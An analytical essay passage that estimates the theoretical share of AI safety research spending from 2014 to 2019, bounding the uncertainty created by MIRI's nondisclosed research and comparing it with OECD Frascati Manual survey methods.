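Spending is easier to measure because MIRI reported all of it, including what it spent on research it did not publish. Let S be the total spending of a set of organisations, T the part known to have paid for theoretical research, and U the part that paid for hidden research. Theory's share of spending is between T/S, if none of the hidden research was theoretical, and (T + U)/S, if all of it was.

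The following example is only illustrative, although the amounts are close to what MIRI, CHAI and Ought spent in 2019. The three groups spend $9.0 million, of which MIRI spends $6.0 million. Assume that 70% of MIRI's spending goes to hidden work, that its public work is all theoretical, and that the other two groups do only empirical research. Then:

- S = $9.0 million
- U = 70% of $6.0 million = $4.2 million
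- T = the remaining $1.8 million
- Lower bound: 1.8 / 9.0 = 20%
- Upper bound: (1.8 + 4.2) / 9.0 = 67%

Leaving out the hidden work gives a theoretical share of 37.5%, or $1.8 million of the $4.8 million in visible spending. This assumes that 37.5% of the hidden research was also theoretical, the same as in the visible research of all three groups. Scaling up from MIRI's public work assumes that all of the hidden research was theoretical, and gives 67%. There is no evidence for either assumption.

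The result depends on how much MIRI hid:

| Share of MIRI's spending that is hidden | Lower bound | Upper bound | Result if hidden work is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| 70% | 20% | 67% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 7% | 67% | 17% |

More secrecy reduces the lower bound but doesn't change the upper bound, which treats everything MIRI did as theory. The distance between the bounds is U/S, so a secretive group creates a lot of uncertainty only if it also accounts for a large share of total spending. If MIRI had spent $600,000 out of $9.0 million and hidden 70% of it, the bounds would have been less than five percentage points apart.

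Outside knowledge can narrow the range. If MIRI's descriptions of its programme establish that at least half of the hidden work was theoretical, the lower bound in the 70% case rises from 20% to 43%. Using the descriptions this way is reasonable, but the narrower range is only as reliable as MIRI's account of research that nobody outside MIRI has examined.

The example also simplifies the real field by treating all of CHAI's work as empirical, which it was not. In 2019, for instance, its founder Stuart Russell published a book on AI for general readers. Classifying the other groups properly would move both bounds by the same amount, so the distance between them would stay the same.

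### Why output has no upper limit

The same method fails for research output, because nobody outside MIRI knows how many results it has. If the visible record were six theoretical papers and fourteen empirical ones, theory's visible share would be 30%. With ten hidden results, the true share could be anywhere from 20% (6 out of 30) to 53% (16 out of 30), and with 100, anywhere from 5% to 88%. As the number of hidden results grows, the bounds approach 0% and 100%, and the visible count becomes uninformative.

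MIRI's budget is a poor guide to how much research it could have produced. In 2014 it spent about $56,000 per listed article, and at that rate its 2019 budget would have paid for 108. At the 2017 rate of about $303,000, it would have paid for 20. These guesses differ by a factor of five, and both are based on the assumption that MIRI worked as it had before, although it had hired engineers and largely stopped writing papers.

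It is also unclear what would count as one result. In its review of 2018, MIRI described a method by Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen for fitting logical induction into a more standard theory of probability. MIRI had not yet written the method up and noted that the solution was "arguably cheating". Outsiders knew roughly what the result was but could not read it, so anyone counting results would have to class it as published or hidden, though neither label quite fits.

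### How much did MIRI hide?

MIRI does not appear to have published a figure for the hidden share of its research, but its statements set some rough limits.

In December 2019, MIRI wrote that most of its work was not public-facing, which puts the hidden share above 50%. A year later, MIRI said that the 2017 programme had been its largest focus for several years and that most of its other research was also nondisclosed by default. If the programme took a third of the research effort and MIRI hid just over half of the rest, the hidden share was about 67%. If the programme took half, the hidden share was about 75%. These figures could be somewhat too high, since MIRI eventually wrote up some of the work that was nondisclosed by default.

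Counting people gives a similar estimate. MIRI had roughly 13 research staff in autumn 2018, and four of them (Garrabrant, Abram Demski, Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen) appear in its list of that year's public results. If those four did only public work and the rest did only hidden work, the hidden share was 69%. Treating Edward Kmett's work on programming languages as public lowers it to 62%. By late 2019 MIRI had about 19 research staff. Three of them (Hubinger, Garrabrant and Demski) published regularly the next year, which suggests a hidden share of up to 84%.

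The assumption behind these headcounts is crude. Researchers who published may have spent much of their time on private work, and others may have contributed to public work without being named. Still, the different approaches all give estimates between 60% and 85% for 2018 and 2019, so the 70% in the worked example is plausible, though it is not a measurement.

The hidden share of spending also differs somewhat from the hidden share of research time, because MIRI spent a lot on things that were neither theory nor experiment. In 2018 it exceeded its planned spending by about $300,000 on securing and renovating an office and by about $170,000 on its nine interns. The bounds in this section divide such costs between hidden and public work in the same proportion as the research. Excluding them would mean also excluding the other groups' rent and recruitment from the total. If those groups had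 similar overheads, the bounds would barely change.

### Before and after 2017

MIRI hid little of its research before 2017. In its 2017 strategy, MIRI acknowledged that it had already done some non-public work and said this would become a larger focus. It kept logical induction confidential for part of 2016, but this only delayed publication and left no gap in the public record.

MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy in November 2018 but wrote that it had been withholding more and more of its results since early 2017. Outsiders can therefore see only part of its work from 2017 to 2019, when it spent $11.8 million, or 73% of its six-year total. Counting from the announcement instead would cast doubt only on its 2019 spending, which was 37% of the total.

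The table compares MIRI's theoretical research with the field's total technical spending. It uses the earlier totals, which are partly forecasts and estimates, and assumes that MIRI hid 70% of its work each year from 2017 on.

| Period | MIRI's spending | Technical total | MIRI's hidden spending | MIRI's theoretical research as a share of the technical total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | $4.4 million | $8.0 million | Little | About 55% |
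| 2017–2019 | $11.8 million | $32.4 million | $8.3 million | 11% to 37% |
| All six years | $16.2 million | $40.3 million | $8.3 million | 20% to 40% |

The last column covers only MIRI's contribution. Theoretical work by other groups would add to it, so theory's full share was higher than the lower figures and may have been higher than the upper ones. For 2014 to 2016, MIRI's spending alone shows that about half of technical spending went to theory. The 55% is slightly too high because it counts all of MIRI's spending as theoretical, although a few of its papers in those years were about strategy or ethics.

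For 2017 to 2019, even the upper figure for MIRI is below its share in the earlier period. Unless the spending totals are badly wrong, secrecy therefore doesn't account for the decline in MIRI's theoretical contribution relative to the field. The size of the decline is much less certain, and could be about a third if all of MIRI's hidden work was theoretical or four fifths if none of it was.

The 70% assumption is probably too high for 2017 because the private programme was only getting started. Lowering it to 30% for that year raises the bottom of the 2017–2019 range from 11% to 14%. The effect is small because MIRI spent more than four fifths of the three-year total in 2018 and 2019.

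Projecting MIRI's earlier plans forward to fill the gap would be risky. The split between agent foundations and machine learning that MIRI (2016) planned was out of date within a year. MIRI says that the researchers working on the machine learning agenda moved on to other projects in 2017, and that this was the main reason its spending that year differed from its projection.

### Unpublished research at companies

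OpenAI's 2018 charter said that it published "most of our AI research", which implies that OpenAI, like MIRI, left some of its work unpublished. OpenAI expected to publish less in the future, but it also expected sharing safety research to become more important. The charter does not establish how much safety research OpenAI held back, or whether it held back a larger share of that research than of its other work.

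Companies probably left some safety work unpublished for more ordinary reasons. An engineer who fixes a dangerous fault in a product may have no reason to write a paper about it. Because companies were training machine learning systems, their unpublished work was probably more empirical than MIRI's. A count of papers would then understate empirical research at companies and leave out much of MIRI's research. The two errors could partly cancel out, but nobody has the figures to check.

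Spending totals can in principle include this work, because Farquhar based his company figures in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* on researchers' time, not on their papers. But the company totals are guesses, so both the total and its split between theoretical and empirical research are uncertain. For MIRI, only the split is uncertain, because its total, S, is known to the dollar.

A rough calculation for 2019 uses the earlier estimate that companies spent $6.0 million of the $15.1 million technical total. MIRI's hidden work, at 70% of its budget, puts the upper and lower bounds on theory's share 28 percentage points apart. If nothing is known about the type of safety work companies left unpublished, the gap grows by another 8 points if that work was a fifth of their total, or by 20 points if it was half. These additions would be considerably smaller if some of the work could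 be classified from what is known of the companies' methods.

### How official statistics would handle the problem

Governments face a similar problem when they measure research, because businesses keep much of theirs secret. Their standard guide comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 1963* (1963) set out a standard for surveys of the money and people devoted to research and development. The surveys ask organisations what they spend, so the results do not depend on what anyone publishes.

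The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) divides research and development into three types by purpose:

- **Basic research** seeks new knowledge about the foundations of phenomena, with no particular use in view.
- **Applied research** also seeks new knowledge, but mainly for a specific practical aim.
- **Experimental development** uses existing knowledge to make new products or processes, or to improve old ones.

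Basic research can be "experimental or theoretical", so these types do not match the division between theory and experiment. A mathematician proving theorems about ideal agents and an experimenter studying how neural networks represent the world could both be doing basic research. The manual also has a subcategory, "oriented basic research", for work that people expect to help with recognised or future problems, and agent foundations fits it well.

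The 2017 programme may also count as oriented basic research. MIRI wanted an alternative to gradient descent, which sounds like a practical aim, but it called the work "blue sky" research and guessed that most outsiders would see no practical interest in it. If both the programme and agent foundations count, much of the uncertainty disappears. In the worked example, all of MIRI's $6.0 million would be basic research, and basic research would make up at least 67% of the total regardless of how much MIRI hid. But that figure would not rebut the criticism that the early field neglected machine learning, because basic research can include experiments on learning systems.

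Under the OECD's manual, a project can count as research even if its results are negative or a business keeps them secret. But the knowledge must be transferable, so results cannot remain only in the researchers' minds. Much of the progress Soares reported in 2019 consisted of feeling less confused, and that work would qualify only if MIRI kept records that another researcher could use. The manual also excludes vocational training, so some of the cost of MIRI's workshops for computer scientists might not count as research spending.

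A survey of this kind could have removed most of the uncertainty about MIRI without exposing any of its ideas. Each year, MIRI could have reported what fraction of its research budget went to proofs and conceptual work and what fraction to experiments on learning systems. The survey would need to specify learning systems, because MIRI might have included most of its 2017 programme if asked about experiments in general. MIRI already published budgets and rated its own progress by research area. One number a year could have replaced the worked example's range of 20% to 67% with a single estimate.
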